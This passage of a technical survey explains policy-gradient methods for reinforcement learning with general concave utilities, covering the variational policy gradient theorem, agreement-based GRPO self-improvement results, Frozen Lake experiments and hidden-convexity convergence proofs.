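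Different choices of $\mathcal R$ give different targets. Choosing the negative entropy encourages diverse answers. The best target is then proportional to $\nu_\pi^{-1/\beta}$, which favours rare answers, and the reward is $-\log\nu_\pi$ up to a constant. If six of eight sampled texts give answer A and two give answer B, each A receives a reward of about 0.29 and each B about 1.39. Other researchers had already used this reward as a heuristic. When $\mathcal R$ instead enforces limits on the average toxicity of answers, the game gives the same Lagrange multiplier updates as the constrained problems above.

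Mohri and colleagues state that the game converges if the players alternate exact best responses. But it can fail to converge even with two answers that are equally likely under $\pi_0$. Each pair of moves changes the odds between the answers from $o$ to $o^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, a model that initially gives the first answer 60% of the time moves to 31%, then 84%, then 4%, getting further from the optimum of 50% each time. The practical algorithms take small policy steps with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several outputs for the same prompt, and small steps can avoid this overshooting. Mohri and colleagues also describe no-regret updates, for which the average converges at rate $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

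The experiments tested the approach on self-improvement without correct answers to learn from. The model answered each question and a paraphrase of it, and the training rewarded agreement between the answers. Coherence-GRPO rewards texts whose answer matches the most common one across both versions. Pairwise-GRPO rewards texts for their average similarity to the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and of exact matches on TriviaQA (general knowledge questions).

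| Model and test | Before | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, TriviaQA | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

Both methods helped on mathematics, but only Pairwise-GRPO helped much on general knowledge, where correct answers can differ in wording, so a vote on exact answers works less well. The gains are evidence for rewarding agreement more than for the game itself. In theory, the best target for agreement is the geometric mean of the answer distributions, but calculating it takes too much computation. Coherence-GRPO uses a majority vote instead, which the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover.

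## The policy gradient as the solution of a saddle-point problem

The games in the previous section use the Fenchel conjugate to search for a policy. In 2020 Zhang, Koppel and colleagues used it more narrowly, to compute the gradient of the utility at a fixed policy. Their variational policy gradient theorem was the first gradient result for general concave utilities. The simpler chain-rule formula followed a year later.

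They considered the chain rule but judged both of its factors, the pseudo-reward and the Jacobian of the occupancy measure, hard to estimate. The pseudo-reward depends on the occupancy measure, a distribution whose estimates tend to converge slowly when the space is large. They used the conjugate to write the gradient without either factor.

### The theorem and its derivation

Let $V(\theta;z)=\langle z,\lambda^{\pi_\theta}\rangle$ be the return of the current policy under a reward function $z$, which can be any vector with one entry per state-action pair. For a concave utility, the conjugate is $F^*(z)=\inf_\lambda\langle\lambda,z\rangle-F(\lambda)$. If $F$ is concave and continuously differentiable near $\lambda^{\pi_\theta}$, then

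$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=\lim_{\delta\to0^+}\ \arg\max_x\ \inf_z\Big\{V(\theta;z)+\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta;z)^\top x-F^*(z)-\frac\delta2\|x\|^2\Big\}.$$

The vector $x$ has one entry per policy parameter, and its optimal value tends to the gradient. The formula uses only the function $F^*$, which the designer works out in advance, and the return and ordinary policy gradient for a fixed reward $z$. The agent can estimate the return and this policy gradient from episodes.

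To derive it, write $\lambda$ for the current occupancy measure and $J$ for its Jacobian $\nabla_\theta\lambda$. The ordinary policy gradient for reward $z$ is $J^\top z$, so the first two terms in the bracket combine:

$$V(\theta;z)+\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta;z)^\top x=\langle z,\ \lambda+\delta Jx\rangle.$$

To first order, $\lambda+\delta Jx$ is the occupancy measure after the parameters move by $\delta x$. Minimising over $z$ now undoes the conjugate, because a concave function is the lowest of its tangents:

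$$\inf_z\ \langle z,\lambda+\delta Jx\rangle-F^*(z)=F(\lambda+\delta Jx).$$

What remains is to maximise $F(\lambda+\delta Jx)-\frac\delta2\|x\|^2$ over $x$. Let $g=J^\top\nabla F(\lambda)$, which is the gradient according to the chain rule. For small $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives

$$F(\lambda)+\delta\Big(g^\top x-\tfrac12\|x\|^2\Big)+\text{smaller terms},$$

and the bracket equals $\frac12\|g\|^2-\frac12\|x-g\|^2$, which is largest at $x=g$. Without the quadratic penalty, $x$ could grow without limit in the direction of $g$. The full proof also shows that the maximiser stays bounded as $\delta$ shrinks, so the smaller terms really do become negligible.

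The minimising $z$ is $\nabla F(\lambda+\delta Jx)$, which tends to the pseudo-reward. Zhang and colleagues call it the "shadow reward" in their conference slides. In the earlier example with one state, entropy as the utility and an 80% chance of choosing action 1, solving the problem for several values of $\delta$ gives:

| $\delta$ | $x$ for $\theta_1$ | $z$ for action 1 | $z$ for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
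| 1 | −0.172 | −0.706 | 0.367 |
| 0.1 | −0.215 | −0.768 | 0.576 |
| 0.01 | −0.221 | −0.776 | 0.606 |
| limit | −0.222 | −0.777 | 0.609 |

The last row gives the same gradient and pseudo-rewards as the chain rule. Unlike the chain rule, the theorem requires a concave utility, because otherwise the minimisation over $z$ does not recover $F$.

A saddle-point view of policy gradients was not entirely new. Nachum and Dai derived the ordinary policy gradient theorem by writing the return as the solution of a min-max problem over action values and visits. They then used Danskin's theorem, by which the derivative of an optimal value equals the derivative of the objective with the optimal variables held fixed. The same theorem gives a shorter derivation here. Since

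$$F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=\min_z\ V(\theta;z)-F^*(z),$$

the gradient is simply $\nabla_\theta V(\theta;z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the minimiser. An agent that can find $z^*$ therefore needs neither $x$ nor $\delta$.

### Estimating the gradient from episodes

The agent runs the current policy for $n$ episodes of $K$ steps and replaces $V$ and $\nabla_\theta V$ with averages over these episodes. It also limits every entry of $z$ to the range from $-\ell_F$ to $\ell_F$, where $\ell_F$ is a bound on the entries of $\nabla F$. Any method that solves the resulting saddle-point problem will do. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues suggest a primal-dual algorithm that starts from $x=0$ and $z=0$. It repeatedly draws a visited pair $(s,a)$ from the data and updates

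$$z\leftarrow\operatorname{Proj}\Big[z-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\alpha\nabla F^*(z)\Big],$$

$$x\leftarrow x+\beta\Big[\sum_{a'}Q(s,a';z)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)-x\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ is a vector with a 1 for the drawn pair and 0 elsewhere, Proj clips the entries to the allowed range, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. To account for discounting, the agent must draw step $k$ of an episode with probability proportional to $\gamma^k$.

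The first update lowers the reward of the pair just drawn. The term $\nabla F^*(z)$ is the occupancy measure for which $z$ would be the correct pseudo-reward, so $z$ settles where this implied occupancy matches the actual occupancy. In the two-action example, $\nabla F^*(z)=e^{-z-1}$ for each action. At $z=0$ the implied occupancy of action 1 is 0.368, but the actual occupancy is 0.8, so its reward falls until $e^{-z-1}=0.8$, at $z=-0.777$.

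The second update makes $x$ a running average of ordinary policy gradients under the current $z$. As printed, it omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $x$ tends to $(1-\gamma)$ times the gradient. The omission changes the length of the policy step but not its direction.

The update for $z$ doesn't involve $x$, because the algorithm drops the only term that links them, which is of order $\delta$. The algorithm therefore learns a reward and computes the policy gradient for it at the same time, rather than solving a real game between the two variables.

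The saddle-point formulation still requires estimating the occupancy measure. Let $\widehat\lambda$ be the discounted visit counts in the sampled episodes. The estimated return is $\langle z,\widehat\lambda\rangle$, so as $\delta\to0$ the exact solution for $z$ approaches $\nabla F(\widehat\lambda)$, and $x$ approaches the policy gradient for that reward. This is the chain-rule estimator with the same data used for both the counts and the gradient. The primal-dual algorithm stores the counts indirectly, in a table $z$ of the same size.

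### How accurate the estimate is

The error bound relies on several assumptions:

- $F$ is defined for every real vector with one entry per pair, and the entries of its gradient are at most $\ell_F$ in size whenever the entries of $\lambda$ have absolute values summing to at most $2/(1-\gamma)$.
- Changing $\lambda$ by a total of 1 changes each entry of $\nabla F$ by at most $L_F$.
- Changing each entry of $z$ by at most 1 changes $F^*$ by at most $\ell_{F^*}$, as long as $F^*$ stays finite and the entries of $z$ are at most $2\ell_F$ in size.
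- A constant $C$ limits how quickly the action probabilities change with $\theta$.
- The agent knows the exact action values $Q(s,a;z)$.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues then prove that the mean squared error of the gradient estimate $\widehat g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|\widehat g-\nabla_\theta F\|^2=O\Big(\frac{C^2}{n(1-\gamma)^4}\Big[\ell_F^2+L_F^2\Big(\ell_{F^*}^2+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big]+\gamma^K\Big).$$

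The typical error therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The last term comes from cutting episodes off after $K$ steps.

The fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ also appears for an ordinary reward. Action values can be as large as $\ell_F/(1-\gamma)$, and the gradient sums them over $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps, so its square can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. A nonlinear utility adds the error in $z$, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ because the sampled returns that determine $z$ also grow with the length of the run. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fourth power is $10^8$, and the extra factor raises it to $10^{12}$. For a linear utility, $L_F=0$, and only the term $C^2\ell_F^2/(n(1-\gamma)^4)$ remains.

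The number of states does not appear in the bound. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues point out that the error depends only on the properties of $F$, even though $z$ has many entries, but one of those properties can depend on the number of states. For the utility $-\frac12\|\lambda-\lambda_E\|^2$, which rewards imitating an expert with occupancy measure $\lambda_E$, the constant $\ell_{F^*}$ grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The bound also excludes some of the main applications, namely entropy, KL divergence and logarithmic barriers. These functions are not defined for every vector, and their gradients can be infinite, so they need smoothing first.

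Exact action values are another strong assumption, since the agent needs them for every reward $z$ the algorithm tries. The bound still holds with estimated values if they are unbiased and no larger than order $\|z\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry of $z$. Extra simulated runs can provide such estimates.

### The Frozen Lake experiments

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid world with 16 states and four actions. The agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, which end the episode. The policy was a softmax with one parameter for each of the 64 state-action pairs.

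In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity approached 1 for constrained, exploration and imitation objectives as the number of episodes grew. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper noticed that all the estimates for nonlinear utilities initially pointed away from the true gradient, and that the entropy estimate improved slowly. Another noted that the method converged more slowly than REINFORCE did for an ordinary reward. Part of the reason may be that $x$ follows the gradient for the wrong reward until $z$ has settled.

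The second experiment maximised state entropy over 100,000 episodes, with step sizes of 0.01 for $z$, 0.1 for $x$ and 0.001 for the policy. The trained policy reached a higher entropy than a uniformly random policy and covered the grid much better. The experiment included no comparison with the mixture method of Hazan and colleagues or with any other exploration algorithm.

For the third experiment, they added costly states to represent obstacles and maximised

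$$V(\theta;r)+\beta\log\big(C-V(\theta;c)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of each step, $C$ is now the limit on the total cost, and $\beta$ is the weight of the barrier rather than a step size. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. They trained policies with $\beta=0$, 1, 2 and 4 for 10,000 episodes each. With $\beta=0$ the agent earned the highest reward but hit obstacles most often, while $\beta=4$ gave the lowest cost and the lowest reward. The policy trained with a barrier kept mostly to paths away from the obstacles. The size of the cost is unclear, since the appendix gives an obstacle's reward as −0.4 in one place and −0.2 in another.

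This barrier objective doesn't need a saddle-point problem at all. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta;r)-\frac{\beta}{C-V(\theta;c)}\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta;c),$$

so the agent only has to estimate two ordinary policy gradients and one expected cost. The fraction acts as a price on cost. If the expected cost is 0.5 below the limit, then $\beta=1$ makes one unit of cost count as much as two units of reward, and $\beta=4$ makes it count as much as eight. A trade-off between reward and cost is what this objective should produce under any working optimiser.

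The experiments show that the estimator can find the right direction and that following it improves the policy. The estimator avoids visit counts so that it can help in large state spaces, but the experiments can't show whether it does, because 64 pairs are easy to count. In fact, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues computed the "true" gradient for the first experiment with the chain rule, using REINFORCE for the Jacobian and additional simulated episodes for the derivative of the utility.

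### The return to the chain rule

In 2021 several of the same researchers adopted the chain rule as their main method, partly because they wanted to train teams. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) considers several cooperating agents, each with a utility that depends on its own visits. The derivative of the team's occupancy measure depends on every agent's policy, so no agent can compute it alone. In the paper's algorithm, each agent counts its own visits and evaluates the gradient of its utility at those counts to obtain a shadow reward. It then trains a critic, a model that predicts action values under this reward, and shares the critic's parameters with neighbouring agents.

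They also tested the algorithm with a single agent on the hill-climbing car task, with the state space divided into a 12×11 grid. Over 40 rounds of training, the car's visits spread over more of the grid. In a task with two agents, each agent had to estimate only 100 visit frequencies, compared with 10,000 for the pair. The team explored better than one trained with Hazan and colleagues' method.

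The other reason was that the saddle-point method is difficult. Zhang, Ni and colleagues describe using it to estimate even a single gradient as "highly nontrivial". When they used the chain rule instead, REINFORCE handled the Jacobian, so they only had to estimate the occupancy measure, which they did by counting visits.

The saddle-point method adds an inner loop to every gradient step. This loop needs two step sizes, a limit on $z$ and a stopping rule, and it must run again after each policy update, although it can start from the previous $z$. For entropy, every inner iteration changes every entry of $z$, because $\nabla F^*(z)$ has no zero entries. With 10,000 state-action pairs and 1,000 inner iterations, one gradient takes 10 million changes to entries of $z$. The chain-rule method evaluates $\nabla F$ once at the visit counts. The exact solution of the sampled saddle-point problem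 gives the same estimate as the chain-rule method, so the extra computation does not improve accuracy.

The saddle-point form could still be useful if the state space is too large for a table. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a single sampled visit gives an unbiased gradient for $z$. An agent could therefore train a neural network to represent $z$ without counting visits, though with some approximation error. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues neither analysed nor tested this version. Later work has mostly kept the chain rule and looked for better ways to estimate occupancy. Lin and colleagues, for example, base their 2026 algorithms on the chain-rule theorem and list the 2020 method among those limited to small, discrete state spaces.

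## Why gradient ascent can reach the global optimum

Gradient ascent finds the best policy only if it doesn't get stuck on a lower peak. The utility's concavity in the occupancy measure doesn't directly prevent this, because gradient ascent changes the policy's parameters, and the utility usually isn't concave in the policy.

Hazan and colleagues prove this for state entropy using a process with six states. From the starting state the agent goes left to state A or right to state B. From A it goes left to state 1 or right to state 2, and from B it goes left to state 2 or right to state 3. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, only the three final states matter. These probabilities fit their construction:

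| Policy | Left at start | Left at A | Left at B | Shares of states 1, 2, 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |

Both original policies have the highest possible entropy, $\log 3$, but the policy halfway between them has lower entropy, so entropy is not concave in the policy. The chance of reaching state 1 is a product of two action probabilities, so averaging the policies does not generally average that chance. If we average the occupancy measures instead, the recovered policy goes left with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. It reaches the final states equally often, so its entropy is still $\log 3$.

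### Hidden convexity

A problem has hidden convexity if it is nonconcave in the variables the algorithm adjusts but becomes concave after a reversible change of variables. Here the change is from policy parameters to occupancy measures. Only the proof uses this change, so the agent never has to carry it out.

The two-state process with $\gamma=0.8$ shows why the change helps. The agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 with probability $p$ at each step, and then stays there, so it spends a share $1/(1+4p)$ of its discounted time in state 1. At $p=1$ the share is 0.2 and the state entropy is 0.500. The optimum is at $p=0.25$, where the share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693. The entropy is not concave in $p$. Going a tenth of the way from $p=1$ to $p=0.25$ raises it to 0.518, while a concave function would gain at least a tenth of the total and reach at least 0.520. Going a tenth of the way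 in the occupancy measure instead, to a share of 0.23, raises the entropy to 0.539. The policy with that share moves with probability 0.837.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a convergence proof in 2020. Let $\lambda_k$ be the occupancy measure after $k$ gradient steps, $\lambda^*$ the optimal one, and $\text{gap}_k=F(\lambda^*)-F(\lambda_k)$. Consider the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from $\lambda_k$ to $\lambda^*$. The proof has three steps:

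1. By concavity, the utility at this point is at least $\alpha\,\text{gap}_k$ higher than at $\lambda_k$.
2. Some parameter vector $\theta_\alpha$ produces this occupancy measure. Suppose that the inverse map, from occupancy measures to parameters, is Lipschitz with constant $\ell$, which means that it stretches distances by at most a factor of $\ell$. Then $\theta_\alpha$ is at most $\alpha\ell D$ away from the current parameters $\theta_k$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two occupancy measures.
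3. Suppose that the gradient with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A gradient step of size $1/L$ then reaches a utility of at least $F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})-L\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$ for every allowed $\theta$, including $\theta_\alpha$.

The last step holds because the gradient update maximises the linear approximation of the utility minus $\frac L2\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$. This expression never exceeds the true utility and never falls more than $L\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$ below it. Together the steps give

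$$\text{gap}_{k+1}\le(1-\alpha)\,\text{gap}_k+\alpha^2L\ell^2D^2.$$

The gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so the gain always exceeds the penalty when $\alpha$ is small enough. The gradient step only has to do about as well as one point on the line towards $\lambda^*$, so it doesn't have to follow that line.

### Stationary points and convergence rates

The same reasoning shows that gradient ascent has nowhere to get stuck. Moving a small fraction $\alpha$ along the line gains at least $\alpha\,\text{gap}$ and changes the parameters by at most $\alpha\ell D$. Some allowed direction therefore has a slope of at least $\text{gap}/(\ell D)$, and so

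$$\text{gap}\le\ell D\,\|\nabla_\theta F\|.$$

An ε-stationary policy is then $\ell D\varepsilon$-optimal, and a stationary point is a global optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove the second claim for every concave utility that is continuous around the set of occupancy measures, even if it is not differentiable everywhere.

The Lipschitz condition on the inverse is essential. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) illustrates this with toy problems, one of which amounts to maximising $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. With $u=x^2$ the objective is $u$, which is linear, and the change of variables is reversible, but the inverse $x=\sqrt u$ is not Lipschitz at $u=0$. The slope of $x^2$ at $x=0$ is zero, so gradient ascent that starts there never leaves the worst point. Reaching $u=\alpha$ from there takes a step of length $\sqrt\alpha$, so the gain per unit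 of distance is $\sqrt\alpha$, which goes to zero as the step shrinks. If $x$ has to be at least some $\delta>0$, the inverse is Lipschitz and gradient ascent no longer gets stuck.

Choosing the best $\alpha$ at each step gives the convergence rate. Once the best $\alpha$ is at most 1, which happens after one step at the latest, the gap shrinks by at least $\text{gap}_k^2/(4L\ell^2D^2)$ per step. Its reciprocal therefore grows by at least a fixed amount each time, which leads to

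$$\text{gap}_k\le\frac{4L\ell^2D^2}{k+1}.$$

Halving the error takes twice as many steps. General theory for nonconvex problems guarantees only that the gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$.

Convergence is much faster if the utility is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward by at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. The point on the line then gains an extra $\frac\mu2\alpha(1-\alpha)\|\lambda^*-\lambda_k\|^2$, which cancels the penalty if $\alpha=1/(1+2L\ell^2/\mu)$. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most $1-\alpha$. (The published theorem omits the 2, but the two terms in its proof don't balance without it.) If $L\ell^2/\mu=50$, about 460 steps divide the gap by 100, and another 460 divide it by 100 again. At the slower rate, each such improvement takes 100 times as many steps as the last.

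Zhang and colleagues conclude that a general utility can be easier to optimise than an ordinary return, because it can be strongly concave while the return is linear. The negative squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure is strongly concave. State entropy generally is not, because it does not depend on how the visits to a state divide among the actions. In the two-state process, with $q$ the probability of moving out of state 2, every policy with $p-q=1/4$ maximises state entropy, whereas a strongly concave utility has a single optimal occupancy measure. Entropy without smoothing also has no finite $L$.

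### The bound for tabular policies

A tabular policy stores every action probability separately, and after each gradient step the algorithm projects the probabilities in each state back onto valid ones. The inverse map, given in the first section, divides the visits to a state-action pair by the visits to its state. Dividing by a small number magnifies differences, so the inverse map stretches distances most at states the agent rarely visits. The agent starts in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$, so it visits $s$ at least $\rho(s)$ times on average. If every $\rho(s)$ is positive, the inverse map's Lipschitz constant is therefore finite. Zhang and colleagues show that it is at most $2/\min_s\rho(s)$ when the distance between occupancy measures is the sum of absolute differences.

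Their bound for this case is

$$\text{gap}_k\le\frac{20L|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(k+1)}\Big(\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\rho(s)}\Big)^2,$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in $s$. The ratio in brackets, the distribution mismatch, is large if the optimal policy spends much of its time in states where runs rarely start.

For an ordinary return with rewards between 0 and 1, $L=2\gamma|A|/(1-\gamma)^3$. Zhang and colleagues compare the resulting number of steps with the earlier bound of Agarwal and colleagues for the same algorithm. With $M$ for the mismatch, the two are of order

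$$\frac{|S||A|M^2}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|S||A|M^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants, and the improvement comes from the analysis alone. *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* lists two other bounds of order $1/\varepsilon$ for ordinary returns and exact gradients, one by Mei and colleagues (2020) for softmax policies and one by Xiao (2022) for tabular policies.

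Even the improved bound is far too loose to predict training times. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a mismatch of 10, it guarantees a gap of at most 1 only after about $1.6\times10^{16}$ steps, in a problem where returns can be as high as 100. The bound is useful because it shows that there is no local maximum below the global one and that the error falls at least as fast as $1/k$.

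### When runs never start in some states

The two-state process with a fixed start in state 1 violates the assumption on $\rho$, and gradient ascent can fail there. Suppose that moving out of state 1 gives a reward of $-1$, staying in state 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and all other rewards are 0. The best policy moves to state 2 immediately and stays there, for a return of $-1+0.8\times5=3$.

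Now take a policy that always stays in state 1 and would leave state 2 immediately if it got there. Its return is 0. Moving slightly more often lowers the return, since each move gives a reward of −1 and the agent leaves state 2 before receiving any positive reward. Changing the rule in state 2 has no effect, because the agent never gets there. The policy is a local maximum, even though the objective is an ordinary return.

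The objective increases from here along the straight line in the occupancy measure. But 1% of the way along it, the recovered policy leaves state 1 with probability 0.002 and always stays in state 2. A tiny change in the occupancy measure thus requires completely reversing the policy in state 2, so no finite $\ell$ exists.

If runs start in state 2 with probability 0.1, the agent learns to stay there, which makes moving there worthwhile. The bound is proportional to the square of the mismatch, which is 8.2 here, so the mismatch multiplies the bound by 67. With a starting probability of 0.01, that factor is about 6,400.

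For an ordinary return, a designer can solve the problem by training from a wider range of starting states, because some policy is optimal from all of them. With a nonlinear utility, widening the range changes the task. As shown earlier, the policies that maximise state entropy from state 1 differ from those that maximise it from state 2.

### Softmax and neural network policies

Softmax policies do not fully satisfy the assumptions, even if every state has a positive starting probability. Adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so many parameter vectors share one occupancy measure. Requiring each state's parameters to sum to zero removes this redundancy.

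A more serious difficulty is that the softmax flattens out when an action becomes rare. For example, the nearly stationary policy from the first section moves out of state 1 with probability $p=0.001$. The slope of its return is about 20 when $p$ itself is the parameter, but the softmax multiplies that slope by $p(1-p)\approx0.001$, which leaves 0.02. The inverse map stretches distances about 1,000 times as much as it does with $p$ as the parameter, and this factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

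In the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the softmax parameters to a bounded set and warn that the theorem may not hold for general softmax policies without additional regularisation. One suitable restriction caps the ratio between any two action probabilities in the same state. The cap is a linear constraint on $\lambda$, so the allowed occupancy measures still form a convex set. Gradient ascent then converges to the best policy within the cap, which may be worse than the best policy overall. Loosening the cap narrows this gap but weakens the bound. If the smallest allowed probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, $\ell$ grows about tenfold and the $\ell^2$ term about a hundredfold.

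The softmax bound of order $1/\varepsilon$ is consistent with the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues, because the rate in ε omits a constant factor that can be enormous. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* notes that preconditioning, which rescales the gradient, can reduce this slowness but often takes a lot of computation. It instead proposes a different family of functions for turning parameters into probabilities, with a matching regulariser.

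A small neural network fails the assumptions in another way, since it has too few parameters to set the action probabilities in each state separately. The simplest example is a policy for the two-state process that moves with the same probability $p$ in both states. Suppose that staying in state 1 earns 1, moving out of state 2 earns 2, and runs start in state 1. The return is 5 at $p=0$, 3.5 at $p=0.5$ and 4.44 at $p=1$. Gradient ascent that starts at $p=0.5$ climbs to $p=1$ and misses the optimum at $p=0$. To reach the point halfway between the occupancy measures at $p=0$ and $p=1$, an agent would have to stay sometimes in state 1 but never in state 2. No shared $p$ allows this, so the attainable occupancy measures form a curve instead of a convex set.

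For ordinary returns, Bhandari and Russo proposed other conditions under which stationary policies are optimal. One is that the policy class must contain the improved policies obtained from its members. The shared-parameter policy also fails this condition, because at $p=1$ the improved policy would stay in state 1 and keep moving in state 2. Zhang and colleagues leave open how the two sets of conditions relate.

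Large networks have the opposite problem, as many different weights produce the same policy. The proof still works in this case, since it only needs one nearby parameter vector for each point on the line. Later papers therefore assume a local version, in which the map is invertible around each parameter vector and nearby parameters can always reach a short piece of the line towards the optimum. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* uses this assumption but calls it strong and delicate to relax. The assumption also requires one Lipschitz constant for all parameters, which an unrestricted softmax cannot provide.

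### A proof through ordinary rewards

*On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that paper, contains a new proof for tabular policies. The proof reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning at each step instead of mapping occupancy measures back to policies.

Let $r=\nabla F(\lambda)$ be the pseudo-reward at the current policy. The policy's exploitability, introduced with the mean-field game, bounds how far its utility falls short:

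$$F(\lambda^*)-F(\lambda)\ \le\ \max_{\pi'}\langle r,\lambda^{\pi'}\rangle-\langle r,\lambda\rangle.$$

The right side is the current policy's shortfall in an ordinary problem with the fixed reward $r$. Agarwal and colleagues had already shown that a small gradient implies a small shortfall in such problems.

To see why, let $\pi'$ be an optimal policy for $r$. The shortfall equals the sum over states of how often $\pi'$ visits the state, times the average advantage there of the actions that $\pi'$ chooses. The policy gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by the visits of the current policy. Exchanging one set of weights for the other costs at most a factor of

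$$\kappa=\frac1{1-\gamma}\max_s\frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for the fixed reward $r$ is also the gradient of the utility. The result is an inequality of the kind known as gradient domination:

$$F(\lambda^*)-F(\lambda)\ \le\ \kappa\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,\langle\bar\pi-\pi,\nabla_\pi F(\lambda^\pi)\rangle.$$

The maximum on the right is the largest improvement from switching to another policy, as estimated from the gradient. If it is zero, the current policy is optimal.

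On their conference poster, Barakat and colleagues allow any distribution with positive probabilities in the denominator of $\kappa$, but it has to be the starting distribution used to compute the gradient. In the example where runs never start in state 2, the right side is zero for any finite $\kappa$, while the policy falls short of the optimum by 3.

The mismatch factor here depends on the best policy for the current pseudo-reward rather than for the utility, so it changes during training. When the utility is entropy, that policy favors rarely visited states, where $\rho$ may be small. But the factor never exceeds $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s))$, so the inequality is enough to prove convergence to the optimum. Combining the inequality with the standard $1/\sqrt k$ bound for projected gradient steps gives a slower rate than the $1/k$ of Zhang and colleagues.

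The new proof needs no inverse map, and Barakat and colleagues expect it to extend to non-tabular policies. For a softmax policy, each entry of the gradient contains an extra factor $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the corresponding inequality divides by the probability of a good action. Rare actions therefore remain a difficulty, but their effect is now an explicit quantity that an analysis can track. The paper also gives a guarantee for large state spaces, where the agent approximates the occupancy measure.

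### Hidden convexity with noisy gradients

All these rates assume exact gradients. Fatkhullin and colleagues develop a general theory for noisy ones, which also covers problems such as inventory control and power control in communication systems. They minimise a convex cost, but the results apply equally to maximising a concave utility. Their algorithm takes one noisy gradient per step and projects the result back onto the allowed set. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate, the version with momentum, which averages recent gradients, needs on the order of

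$$\frac{L\ell^2}{\varepsilon}+\frac{L\ell^4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^3}$$

steps to bring the expected error of its last iterate down to ε, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the set. Without noise, only the $1/\varepsilon$ term remains. With noise, halving ε takes up to eight times as many steps. Under strong convexity the noisy term is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

The factor $\ell^4$ can be very large. For tabular policies, the bound on $\ell$ is proportional to $1/\min_s\rho(s)$, so having ten times as many equally likely starting states multiplies the bound on $\ell^4$ by 10,000.

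Hidden convexity alone does not guarantee that a problem is practical to solve. Fatkhullin and colleagues describe a function, studied by Jarre, that has hidden convexity and a single minimum. It penalises departures from a chain of equations in which each variable is a quadratic function of the previous one. A small change in the first variable can grow up to fourfold at each link in the chain, so $\ell$ is exponentially large. From a certain starting point, any method that lowers the function at every step needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to reduce it by 75%.

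Fatkhullin and colleagues assume unbiased gradient estimates, but in reinforcement learning the usual estimate for a nonlinear utility is biased. The earlier proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't readily extend to noisy gradients without large batches. Methods designed for general utilities reduce the noise by reusing old trajectories, and the best of them need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples.

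### What remains without concavity

If the utility is not concave, gradient ascent still converges to stationary policies under the usual smoothness conditions, but these may be far from optimal. In the earlier example with a penalty on reward variance, the utility is $2x^2-x$, where $x$ is the share of time in state 2. The utility decreases until $x=0.25$ and increases after that. If the initial policy moves out of state 1 with probability 0.1, $x$ starts just above 0.25 and gradient ascent reaches the maximum utility of 0.48. If that probability is initially 0.05, gradient ascent moves $x$ back to 0, where the utility is 0.

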